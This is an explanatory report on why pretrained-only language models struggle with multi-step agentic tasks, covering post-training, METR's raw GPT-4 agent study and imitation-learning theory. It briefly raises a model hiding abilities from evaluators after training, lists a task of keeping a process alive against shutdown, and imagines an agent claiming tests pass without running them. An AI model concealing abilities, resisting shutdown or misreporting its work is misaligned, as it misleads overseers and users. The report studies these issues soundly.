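# Why pretrained-only language models struggle with multi-step agentic work

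## Pretrained-only models, post-training and the agent loop

A pretrained-only language model is a neural network trained only to predict how text continues. Its training data, mostly web pages, books and program code, give it broad knowledge of facts, programming languages and writing styles. Chatbots and coding agents all start as pretrained-only models, which developers then train further in stages called post-training. In agentic work, a model repeatedly acts on a computer or some other environment, sees the result and chooses its next action. Pretrained-only models complete far fewer agentic tasks than the post-trained models built from them, although the two share most of their knowledge. Researchers disagree about what post-training adds.

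Post-trained agents have improved a lot. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures them by their time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define as how long people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

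### From text prediction to post-training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is then a product:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts the network to make real text as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all tokens. To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. The training objective includes no term for achieving a goal. It rewards predicting what a document's author wrote next, whether or not it was correct or helpful.

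OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compares GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a post-trained version of it, on a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with similar requests to explain the theory of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT answered that people went to the moon and took pictures of what they saw. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". On a webpage, such a request could plausibly appear in a list of exercises. GPT-3 may have known plenty about the moon landing, but its continuation doesn't show whether it did.

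*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate good responses that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. This stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it is also instruction tuning because the examples pair instructions with responses. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but from different text. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), GPT-3 produced its own responses, and an algorithm made the ones that the reward model scored highly more likely.

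Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They still preferred it in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, so prompting closed less than half of the gap.

Agents go through the same two kinds of training, but on trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task: the model's reasoning, its actions and the observations (the text the environment returns after each action). In SFT, the model imitates successful trajectories produced by a person or a stronger model. Developers usually count only the agent's own tokens in the loss, since the agent will never have to write the observations. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) found in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that training on the tool responses as well made their models worse after fine-tuning. A model can learn a great deal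 from these trajectories, including how to format a command and to run tests after an edit. But it sees only the situations the demonstrator got into, and a good demonstrator avoids most of the trouble a beginner runs into.

Reinforcement learning takes its material from the model's own attempts. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, set out how the agentic form differs from the kind that produced InstructGPT. There, an episode was one prompt and one response a, with a single reward r(a). An agent instead faces a sequence of states. At step t the environment is in state sₜ, the agent sees only part of it, takes action aₜ, and the environment moves to a new state with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). Training then maximises the expected value of

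Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ),

where R is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. In software work the reward often arrives only at the end, when the tests pass or fail. The simplest algorithms compare that reward with a baseline, such as the average over several attempts, and raise or lower the probability of all the actions in the attempt accordingly. The model thus gets practice in the situations that its own mistakes create. On the other hand, if every attempt at a task fails in the same way, there is no difference in reward to learn from.

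### One run through the agent loop

In the simplest sense, an agent is a language model in a loop with tools (cameronrwolfe, *Agentic RL*). The program that runs the loop, called the scaffold or harness, feeds text to the model, executes the actions the model writes and returns the results.

Suppose a user of a small date library reports that its date-parsing function crashes on an empty string, when according to the manual it should return an empty result. The scaffold first puts the bug report and a description of the available actions in the model's context. The model writes a sentence of reasoning, then a command that searches the code for the function's name. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a format in which the command goes between an opening and a closing marker. When the closing marker appears, the scaffold stops the model,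 runs the command and adds the output to the text as an observation. The output shows that the function is in parser.py, and the model's next command prints that file.

After reading the code, the model edits it to return early on an empty string. It runs the tests. The original crash is gone, but another test now fails because the new check also catches a string of spaces, for which the library should raise an error. The model reads the failure message, narrows its check and runs the tests again. They pass, and the model writes a submit action. The scaffold ends the run and collects the changes as a patch, which a separate set of tests grades. Qin and colleagues allow 30 steps for such a run, and their scaffold also ends it if the model gets stuck repeating one action.

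Little of this calls for rare knowledge. Anyone who has read much Python could say how to handle an empty string. The run makes other demands:

- The model must keep to a format. If it leaves out the closing marker, or describes a command in prose where the scaffold expects the command itself, nothing happens in the environment.
- It must persist. A model that stops at a correct diagnosis has written a useful comment on the bug and has fixed nothing.
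- It must recover from errors. The failed test was useful only because the model changed its edit in response; to run the same test again would have wasted a step.
- It must know when to stop. A submission before any edit is an empty patch, while a model that never submits may use up its steps with the right fix already in the file.

The model must follow instructions throughout, since the report or the scaffold may forbid some changes that would make the tests pass. Web text covers these skills unevenly. It has plenty of finished code and discussion of bugs, but it seldom records the whole sequence from the first wrong guess to the final fix, with every command and its output.

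### The benchmarks, and two ways to count success

Research in this field often uses three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks drawn from real GitHub issues, in which the agent must change a project's code so that its tests pass. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 hard, realistic tasks that an agent must complete by typing commands in a terminal. BrowseComp-Plus consists of research questions that require repeated searches through a fixed collection of documents.

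Post-trained models differ widely on these tests. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) lists reported scores of 38.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 6.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 for Nemotron-Nano, a small NVIDIA model, and 79.0% and 78.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Comparing a pretrained model with a post-trained one therefore means little unless both come from the same family. Even within a family, the result can depend on which post-trained model is used, because some developers have released several from one pretrained model.

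The usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Because the model draws its tokens at random, a second attempt may go differently, and researchers also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Run n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, and count the c that succeed. Then

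pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

If a model solves a task in 2 of 8 attempts, its pass@1 is 2/8, or 25%. For pass@4, there are 70 ways to choose four attempts from eight, and 15 of them use only the six failures, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, about 79%. Putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ would give 68%. This shortcut underestimates pass@k on average because (1 − p)ᵏ is a convex function of p, so random errors in p raise the average estimate of the chance of k failures. The bias shrinks as the number of attempts grows. With 50 successes in 200 attempts and k = 10, the shortcut gives 94.4% and the unbiased formula 94.8%.

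The gap between pass@1 and pass@k can be large. Chen and colleagues tested Codex, a GPT model further trained to predict GitHub code, without instruction tuning, on 164 short programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct for 70.2%. But pass@k is only a useful guide if something can pick out the correct attempt, as the unit tests did here. For a user who has no such tests and wants a working patch the first time, pass@1 is the relevant score.

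### Small errors over many steps

If a task takes n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the attempt, then the chance of success is pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes a 30-step task about 21% of the time.

Post-training might greatly improve performance on long tasks by making each step slightly more reliable. By the same calculation, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises the success rate of a 30-step task from 21% to 74%. The more reliable model would seem to have an ability that the other lacks when tested on whole tasks, even though the two would score almost alike on single steps.

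Both assumptions are simplifications. Real agents can recover from errors, as in the date example, where a bad edit used up a few steps but did no lasting harm. If an agent makes an error on 5% of steps but notices and repairs 80% of those errors, only 1% of its steps do lasting damage. Ignoring the extra steps that repairs take, it does as well as an agent that gets 99% of its steps right and repairs nothing. Better recovery can therefore raise the success rate as much as better actions can. Steps are also not independent. Errors that lead to further errors make long runs worse than the formula predicts. If errors are concentrated in a few runs, more of the other runs finish without any, and the formula underestimates the success rate. The formula helps explain why long tasks are hard, but it does not reliably predict how hard a particular task will be.

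### What "base model" can mean

Papers use "base model" in two ways. Strictly, it means a model that has only been pretrained. Papers on reinforcement learning often use it for the model their training run started from, which may already have been instruction-tuned. In that case, a gain over the "base model" measures what the last stage of training added and doesn't show what the model could do before any post-training. This report uses "pretrained-only model" for the strict sense and "starting model" for the model that a given reinforcement learning run started from.

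Even the strict sense of "pretrained-only" has shifted, because pretraining now often includes text that looks like post-training data. Qin and colleagues pretrained a model in five stages, with instruction-following examples in the second and trajectories in the third. Singhal and colleagues describe mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data, as a common step in frontier coding models, and agent records make up 10% of their own mixture. A pretrained-only model from 2026 may therefore have been trained on far more transcripts of assistants and agents at work than GPT-3 was. If it does well as an agent, that may be partly because of training that an earlier developer would have called post-training.

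### Elicitation, reliability or new abilities

One view of post-training is that it works by elicitation: the pretrained-only model already has the ability, and the right prompt, sampling method or a little training can bring it out. OpenAI took this view of InstructGPT in its 2022 announcement, writing that training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. It reasoned that the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, too little to teach much that was new. That argument is weaker now, because post-training can be much larger. The full SFT stage of Singhal and colleagues runs to 100 billion tokens, which may still be a modest share of all the text the model is trained on but could teach it a great deal.

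A second answer is that pretrained-only models are unreliable. On this view, they do the right thing some of the time, and training can make them do it regularly, but no prompt can. Zhang and colleagues come close to this view when they describe reinforcement learning as what turns static abilities, such as planning and tool use, into robust behaviour.

The third possibility is that training adds abilities that the text predictor did not have in any usable form. Singhal and colleagues add trajectories to mid-training because ordinary software data, such as repositories and code changes, lack certain patterns of interaction, including multi-step tool use and recovery from failure. A model trained only on ordinary text would therefore have had little chance to learn these patterns, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

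The three answers can all be true of different abilities in the same model. A prompt might be enough to get the format of a command right, while recovering from errors takes training. Pass@k is of limited use in telling the answers apart. A pretrained-only model that succeeds once in 100 attempts must have had what the task required, unless it made a lucky guess. But at small k, greater reliability also raises the score. If the chance of success per attempt goes from 10% to 30%, pass@3 goes from 27% to 66% with no new ability involved. Failure at large k also proves little about long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time and never recovers from a mistake would complete a 100-step task about once in five billion attempts. Counting finished tasks could not distinguish that agent from one that lacked the ability altogether, so an experiment would have to measure success on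 individual steps.

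## METR's test of raw GPT-4 on 195 agent tasks

In *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements* (March 2024), METR directly tested what post-training adds by running raw GPT-4, which had no post-training, and its post-trained successors as agents on the same tasks. Raw GPT-4 completed about 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 release, which OpenAI had post-trained, completed about 30%.

METR ran the study while drafting a protocol for testing whether models have dangerous abilities. A model that looks safe in such a test may become more capable without any new pretraining if its developer improves it, or if someone steals the weights and trains them further. The study was a first attempt to estimate how large a safety margin evaluators should allow for this.

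### The tasks and the agents

The test set had 195 tasks in 12 families. METR's team wrote some of them and took others from public benchmarks.

| Task family | Tasks | Share of score |
|---|---|---|
| Advent of Code 2023 programming puzzles, days 1 to 9 | 9 | 11% |
| Copying a game that runs on a simple web service | 3 | 4% |
| Building a small web server to a specification | 6 | 7% |
| Repairing a faulty server | 17 | 7% |
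| Making a voice clip with a speech-synthesis service | 2 | 2% |
| Keeping a process alive while another program tries to stop it | 4 | 5% |
| Very easy hacking challenges | 2 | 2% |
| Fine-tuning an image classifier | 1 | 1% |
| GAIA, questions for an AI assistant | 49 | 20% |
| GPQA, difficult science questions, with web access | 50 | 20% |
| Fermi estimates, without web access | 38 | 15% |
| Finding the best input to an unknown function | 14 | 6% |

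METR ran each task in the smaller families three times, which gave those families more weight and brought the total to 249 runs per agent. It picked tasks that it guessed would suit the agents of the time. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop its agents, and it believed the models had not seen them in pretraining.

The main comparison used METR's simplest scaffold. A short prompt explained the agent's situation and how to write an action, and the scaffold then extracted the actions from the model's text. The only tools were Bash, for terminal commands, and Python. For raw GPT-4, METR added a few-shot demonstration of how an agent behaves to the prompt.

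Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. METR counts the whole prompt again at every step, so an agent whose prompts averaged 5,000 tokens would use up the budget in about 100 steps. Success rates had levelled off by the 500,000-token limit, so a larger budget would probably have made little difference.

### From 5% to 30%

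In the basic scaffold, raw GPT-4 scored 5±2% and the June 2023 release scored 30±6%. METR reports the gain as 26 percentage points, presumably calculated from the unrounded scores. The margins are 95% confidence intervals that METR calculated by resampling the tasks, so they include uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not from the choice of prompt.

METR then kept the June 2023 model and tried to build a better agent around it. One version used OpenAI's chat format and its syntax for calling tools. The next added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and looking at images. In the most elaborate version, GPT-4 proposed eight actions at every step, and a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions chose among them. That agent reached 38±6%, a further gain of 8 points that was not statistically significant.

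METR compared the effect of post-training with the effect of a better underlying model. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate agent raised its score by about as much as post-training had raised GPT-4's score in the basic agent. METR had developed its techniques mainly on GPT-4 and then applied them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the weaker model may have been able to score higher with techniques developed for it. If so, the gain from switching models would be smaller than measured, and post-training would have improved the score by more than the switch did.

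A difference in pretraining cannot explain the gap between 5% and 30%, because both models come from the same pretrained network. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because it was probably built on a different one. The two models also had the same tasks, tools and budget. Their prompts differed, but the demonstration should have helped the raw model. The remaining difference is OpenAI's post-training, which METR could only study as a whole, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap came from imitating good responses and how much from reinforcement learning.

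By contrast, post-training made almost no difference to GPT-4's scores on multiple-choice exam questions. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the raw model averaged 73.7% on these questions across a set of exams, and the post-trained version averaged 74.0%.

Much of METR's test consisted of questions as well. The last four families in the table make up 151 of the 195 tasks and 61% of the score. Even if all of raw GPT-4's successes were in those families, it solved only about 8% of them by weight. GPQA questions normally come with four possible answers. If METR kept that format, an agent that guessed at random on GPQA and failed everything else would have matched raw GPT-4's score of 5%. METR's questions were harder to answer than an exam's, and many required browsing or calculation. But a score this low suggests that raw GPT-4 often failed to submit a sensible answer, whether or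 not it knew one.

### What could explain the gap

The overall scores are compatible with all three views of post-training. If raw GPT-4 were as capable as the June release but kept to the action format through a whole run only one time in six, it would score 5% where the June release scored 30%, and elicitation would explain the whole gap. If post-training only made each step more reliable, the pⁿ formula would give 5% on a ten-step task at a success rate of 74% per step, and about 30% at 89%. The same scores could also come from a raw model that could not recover from errors and finished only the tasks on which it made none.

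Choosing between these accounts would require reading the failed runs and sorting them, which could be done with METR's own guidelines. METR (2024) calls a failure "spurious" if a little training or a better scaffold would fix it on nearly any task. Its examples include breaking a simple format, giving up with most of the budget left, submitting an answer without checking it, and writing instructions for a human instead of doing the work. "Real" failures, such as forgetting the goal or struggling to use information from earlier in the run, have no obvious fix.

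Some failures of persistence don't fit neatly into either category. The guidelines treat giving up on the whole task as spurious. But METR uses the term "tradeoffs" for cases where an agent drops each approach too soon, without trying to fix its mistakes, because telling it to persist may make it waste its budget on hopeless approaches. On this scheme, post-training provides some easy fixes, but also teaches the model judgement. METR had not tested whether failures fall into these groups, and described its recommendations as informed guesses. The GPT-4 study did not report how the raw model's failures divided among them.

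The weakest part of the evidence is how little effort went into the raw model. METR spent only a day or two on the model's prompt, called its performance poor and thought better results were likely. The four scaffolds for the post-trained models roughly followed the development of METR's agents over the past year. Prompting mattered even for those models. Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent running the same model. METR took this as a sign that slightly different prompts or scaffolding can easily make an agent worse by accident. A pretrained-only model could well be even more sensitive to these differences. The 5% is best read as a lower bound on what raw GPT-4 could do.

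People disagreed about how far the true figure lay above this lower bound. *Run evals on base models too*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, began with the worry that training on human feedback could teach a model to stop showing an ability without removing it. Evaluators who test only the post-trained model would then miss the ability. A commenter cited METR's result in reply, arguing that developers want their models to be good at software and agentic work, so post-training should bring those skills out, and raw models would do worse even with substantial prompting. The commenter still expected prompts designed for raw models to do better than METR's had. For abilities that developers train models to withhold, such as help with weapons, the commenter recommended testing a version trained to be helpful without any restrictions.

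Another participant gave a reason to expect more from better prompts. A language model should perform a task best in the format in which that task appeared in its training data. Chess games on the web mostly appear in a standard notation, so a model will probably play better by continuing a game in that notation than by discussing moves in a chat. Raw GPT-4 might likewise have done better if the record of its run had looked more like the terminal logs and technical write-ups in its training data.

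The choice of tasks may also have widened the gap. For some families, METR first tried an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo on a few tasks and kept the family only if the agent solved at least one. This removed tasks on which post-trained and raw models would both have scored zero. If METR had added enough such tasks to make the set a third larger, the scores would have been 3.75% and 22.5%. The gap would have shrunk from 25 points to less than 19, but the post-trained model would still have solved six times as many tasks. METR emphasised the difference in points, which is more sensitive to this kind of selection than the ratio. In its guide to the study, METR acknowledges that it may have fitted the difficulty too closely to its best GPT-4 agents and so overestimated the effect.

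METR also listed the weight on question answering as a flaw, but its effect is harder to assess. If answering questions takes fewer steps than repairing or building a server, a set with more long tasks might have shown a larger ratio between the two models' scores. But raw GPT-4 may have done so badly on long tasks that the difference in points would have been smaller. Even separate results for coding and computer systems wouldn't settle the matter, because they account for only 41 tasks and 36% of the score.

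METR's main conclusion holds despite most of these objections. Evaluators who test a raw model with a quick prompt will greatly underestimate the agent that someone could make from it, so METR advises them to first fine-tune the model for instruction following and basic agency. METR concluded more tentatively that it might not be easy to make a well post-trained model much more capable, since tools, prompts and a reward model added only 8 points to the June release. However, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface, and it expected that full access to the weights might have produced substantially better results.

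### Repeating the test on newer models

Outsiders cannot easily do the same with today's frontier models, because developers rarely let them use the pretrained-only versions. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-4 API general availability* (2023) that it had no plans to release new models publicly through its plain text-completion interface, the natural one for a pretrained-only model. Researchers with the right contacts could still get raw GPT-4 fairly easily. A participant in *Model access for third parties*, a 2026 LessWrong discussion, recalled that they could get a key by messaging OpenAI, and that most didn't bother because the model was so much less useful than the post-trained one. Another wrote that non-public models from frontier developers are now much harder to get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access as dependent on developers' discretion and often limited to sending inputs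 to a finished model and reading its outputs.

The post-trained GPT-4 models in METR's comparison are also being retired. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company shut down the first GPT-4 release on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the June 2023 release to follow on 23 October.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the experiment possible again. *Before They Can Solve* lists nine pretrained checkpoints alongside post-trained releases from the same families, including models from DeepSeek, Qwen and NVIDIA. With the weights, researchers can work on prompting the raw model for as long as they like and inspect every run.

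METR's percentages come from one 2023 model with a prompt that took a day or two to write, and they are weak evidence of what pretrained-only models can do today. Qin and colleagues gave newer pretrained-only models the start of a run to continue and report success rates of up to 39% on SWE-bench Verified, though that is a different set of tasks.

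## Why a good predictor of experts can be a poor agent

Better prompts might have raised raw GPT-4's score in METR's test, but there are reasons to expect trouble from any agent that acts by predicting what a capable person would do next. A model that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves well enough can play chess this way, but in longer tasks small prediction errors can grow into large ones. Even a model that predicts experts perfectly can fail as an agent, because experts act on knowledge that the model's own actions may not reflect.

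### Compounding error

Researchers in robotics and self-driving cars studied this problem well before today's language models. They often used imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's demonstrations. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, the learner trains to predict what the expert did in each situation the expert met. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) points out that next-token prediction is a special case of behaviour cloning. The text so far is the situation, and the next token is the action.

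Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations in the expert's own runs. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of these errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

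J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε,

where T is the number of steps and J is the expected total cost of a run, with each step costing between 0 and 1. The chance of at least one error in T steps is at most Tε. After an error, the learner may be in a situation the expert never met, where low error in training guarantees nothing. It may then pay the full cost at every remaining step, which adds up to at most T. The product is T²ε.

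This is a worst case, but some problems come close to it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen, in which a learner errs with probability ε when it sees the correct previous output. If it has to rely on its own previous outputs, its expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹) / (4ε) + 1/2.

With ε at 1%, that comes to about 3.9 mistakes in 30 steps and 28.7 in 100. If the same learner always saw correct inputs, it would make only 0.3 mistakes in 30 steps and 1 in 100.

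Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), that trains the learner on situations of its own making. The learner acts, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The learner then trains on all the labels so far, and the cycle repeats. The bound becomes roughly

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

Here ε is the error rate in the situations that arise during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. In the date-parsing example, a bad edit adds little because an expert can undo it in a step or two, but deleting the only copy of a file can add a lot. If u is small, the cost grows in proportion to T. If a single error can ruin the whole run, u can be as large as T and the bound is no better than before. The guarantee also requires an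 expert to label the situations the learner encounters, over a number of training rounds that grows nearly in proportion to uT.

Later work found that even plain imitation can sometimes avoid the quadratic growth. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed the logarithmic loss, which is also the loss that language models minimise. They assumed that the learner chooses from a set of policies that includes the expert's. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the expected shortfall in reward is then at most

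8R log(|Π|/δ) / n,

except with probability δ. R is the largest total reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies in the set, and n is the number of expert runs in the training data. T doesn't appear. If the reward is a single pass or fail at the end, and longer tasks don't require a larger set of policies, they need no more demonstrations than short ones.

The assumption that the set includes the expert's policy is essential. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that without it, next-token training can select a model whose error grows with the length of the sequence, even when the set contains a much better one. Other losses that add up token by token can't fully avoid this. In one of their examples, the assumption fails because a model of limited capacity has to represent all the text on the internet. The theory therefore allows for compounding error in language models but doesn't predict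 how much will occur.

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with two models trained to imitate it on ten bug-fixing problems. They converted the record of each run, turn by turn, into vectors and measured how far the imitators' vectors were from Claude's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising.

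Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, tried the remedy on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Plain imitation of a stronger model raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 11.2% to 22.9%, and a version of DAgger raised it to 27.3%. Imitation alone raised the share of runs that ended with a submitted patch from 52% to 98%. DAgger didn't change that share, so its extra gain came from better patches. Both teams started from post-trained models, so their results show a weakness of imitation but don't measure how much it hurts a pretrained-only model.

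### Auto-suggestive delusion

Compounding error starts with imperfect predictions. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analysed a problem they call auto-suggestive delusion, which better prediction would not solve. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a stock trader.

A stock is equally likely to rise or fall, and a trader has private information about which it will do. The trader buys before a rise, sells before a fall and always makes a profit. A model trains on records of these trades that leave out the private information. Half of the records show a purchase followed by a profit, and the other half show a sale followed by a profit. The model learns to give buying and selling a probability of 1/2 each and to predict a profit with certainty after either, which is the best any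 model could do from these records.

Suppose the model now trades for itself and happens to buy. Its purchase is not evidence that the stock will rise, and the stock is as likely to fall as to rise, so the true probability of a profit is 1/2. The model still puts it at 1 because its purchase looks the same in the record as the trader's purchases, which were evidence of a rise.

In symbols, let θ be the hidden fact and a the action. On seeing an expert take action a, an observer should update by Bayes' rule:

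P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ).

If the model chose action a without access to θ, the probabilities of θ should not change. Ortega and colleagues write this as P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ), where do(a) marks an action that someone set from outside. The delusion comes from using Bayes' rule to update on the model's own action as if an expert had chosen it. A larger model or more records of the same kind would not help, since every action in those records is the expert's.

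A software agent could make the same mistake. Suppose that, after its first edit in the date-parsing run, the model writes that the crash is fixed and the other tests still pass. Coming from a developer, this sentence is good evidence that the fix works, because developers usually run the tests before writing it, even if the output doesn't appear nearby. It is no evidence if the model hasn't run anything, but the most likely continuation is still to close the issue. The model then submits its patch, which still fails on a string of spaces.

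Feedback from the environment doesn't always correct the delusion. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that imitates this expert pulls a wrong lever and treats the pull as the expert's. This multiplies the model's odds that this lever is the best, compared with any other, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the lever doesn't pay, the model divides those odds by 0.75/0.25 = 3. A failed pull therefore still doubles the model's odds on the wrong lever. In two of the three runs they show, the model settled on a wrong lever. When they treated its pulls as interventions, it settled on the best lever in all three.

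*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) tests a similar game over 2,000 steps with different amounts of noise. In the settings where the imitator failed, it kept pulling the first lever it had chosen and was right in about one game in five, no better than chance. Small changes in how often the expert erred, or in how noisy the feedback was, could turn success into failure. Judging by the odds, the imitator gets stuck when the false evidence from its own choices outweighs the feedback. A learner that didn't treat its own pulls as evidence matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

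### Predictor-policy incoherence

Even when nothing about the world is hidden from the model, it may not know what kind of person it is predicting. As a result, it can choose its next action as if someone less capable were going to choose the later ones, a problem Douglas and colleagues named predictor-policy incoherence.

Their example is a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. The best strategy is to pick three diamonds, which always wins. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever cards follow. A player who starts with a diamond but picks a heart later always loses.

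Now train a model on players who choose at random, and have it predict the cards of a player who wins. Decision Transformers, the kind of model that Douglas and colleagues study, work in this way. They train on records that include the outcome, so a user can specify a good outcome and let the model fill in the actions. For the first card,

P(diamond first and win) = 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8

P(heart first and win) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

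P(diamond first | win) = (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3.

The model therefore starts with a heart two times out of three. This is correct as a prediction, because most of the random players who won had started with a heart. But after starting with a diamond, the model would play better than the random players did. Every winner who started with a diamond went on to play two more, so the model would do the same and be certain to win. Its choice of first card doesn't reflect this. The model wins 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of its games, which is better than the random players' 3/8 but well below the 100% it would win by always starting with a diamond.

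By analogy, a model of ordinary programmers might avoid a redesign that pays off only if ten steps in a row go right, because few of the programmers in its data would have finished it. Pretraining text rarely has a label marking success, so a prompt that presents the run as an expert's work serves as a rough substitute. Douglas and colleagues suggest that incoherence might help explain why language models need such careful prompting.

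### Retraining on the model's own actions

Both problems arise because the model learned from other people's actions and now takes its own. Douglas and colleagues show that training the model further on its own actions and their real results can fix both problems. If the model in the stock example trades for a while, about half its purchases end in a loss. After training on records of these trades, it predicts a profit with probability 1/2 instead of treating one as certain, though it still can't tell whether the stock will rise.

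If the model plays the card game over several rounds and is retrained after each round on only the games it won, its probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Its share of wins rises from 2/3 to 3/4, 5/6 and 9/10. Each round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond because the model wins twice as often when it starts with a diamond as when it starts with a heart.

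Douglas and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume a task with finitely many states, actions and steps, in which the model sees the full state and receives a single win-or-lose reward at the end. If the initial policy gives every action some probability in every state, then repeatedly conditioning on success and retraining leads, in the limit, to an optimal policy. For a task with one step, the policy after k rounds is

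πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a) × P(win | a)ᵏ,

so every action that is worse than the best dies out exponentially. For longer tasks, the proof works backwards from the last step. Once later actions are close to optimal, the value of an early action depends on what good play can achieve from there.

The theorem describes a simple form of reinforcement learning with exact probabilities. A real training run includes only a finite number of attempts and can't reinforce a move that never appears in them.

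Douglas and colleagues tested delusion with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, and the other five change from game to game, so the model can learn only the ten fixed settings. The experts in the training data know the whole code and never have to search for it, so the model also learns that the lock opens once someone has flipped the last switches.

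The measure of delusion was the KL divergence between the model's predictions that the lock would open and the true probabilities, which is zero when the two match. Retraining on the model's own games, including its failures, cut the divergence from 1.386 to 0.177, removing most of the false confidence. But the share of locks the model opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model that had trained on random play without any expert games opened 0.05%, so nearly all the useful ability came from imitating experts.

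To test incoherence, the same team trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and then had it play to win against an opponent who moved at random. They scored a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. They measured incoherence as the KL divergence between the model's choices when it plays to win and its choices without that condition. They retrained the model twice on 10,000 of its own games.

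| Model playing to win | Score, moving first | Score, moving second | Incoherence, moving first | Incoherence, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.713 | 0.615 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.823 | 0.678 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.833 | 0.683 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The scores improved in both rounds, but incoherence fell and then rose. In games where the model moved first, incoherence ended higher than it started. The experiment therefore doesn't show that lower incoherence caused the better scores. These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that incoherence disappears in the limit.

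### From small games to language models

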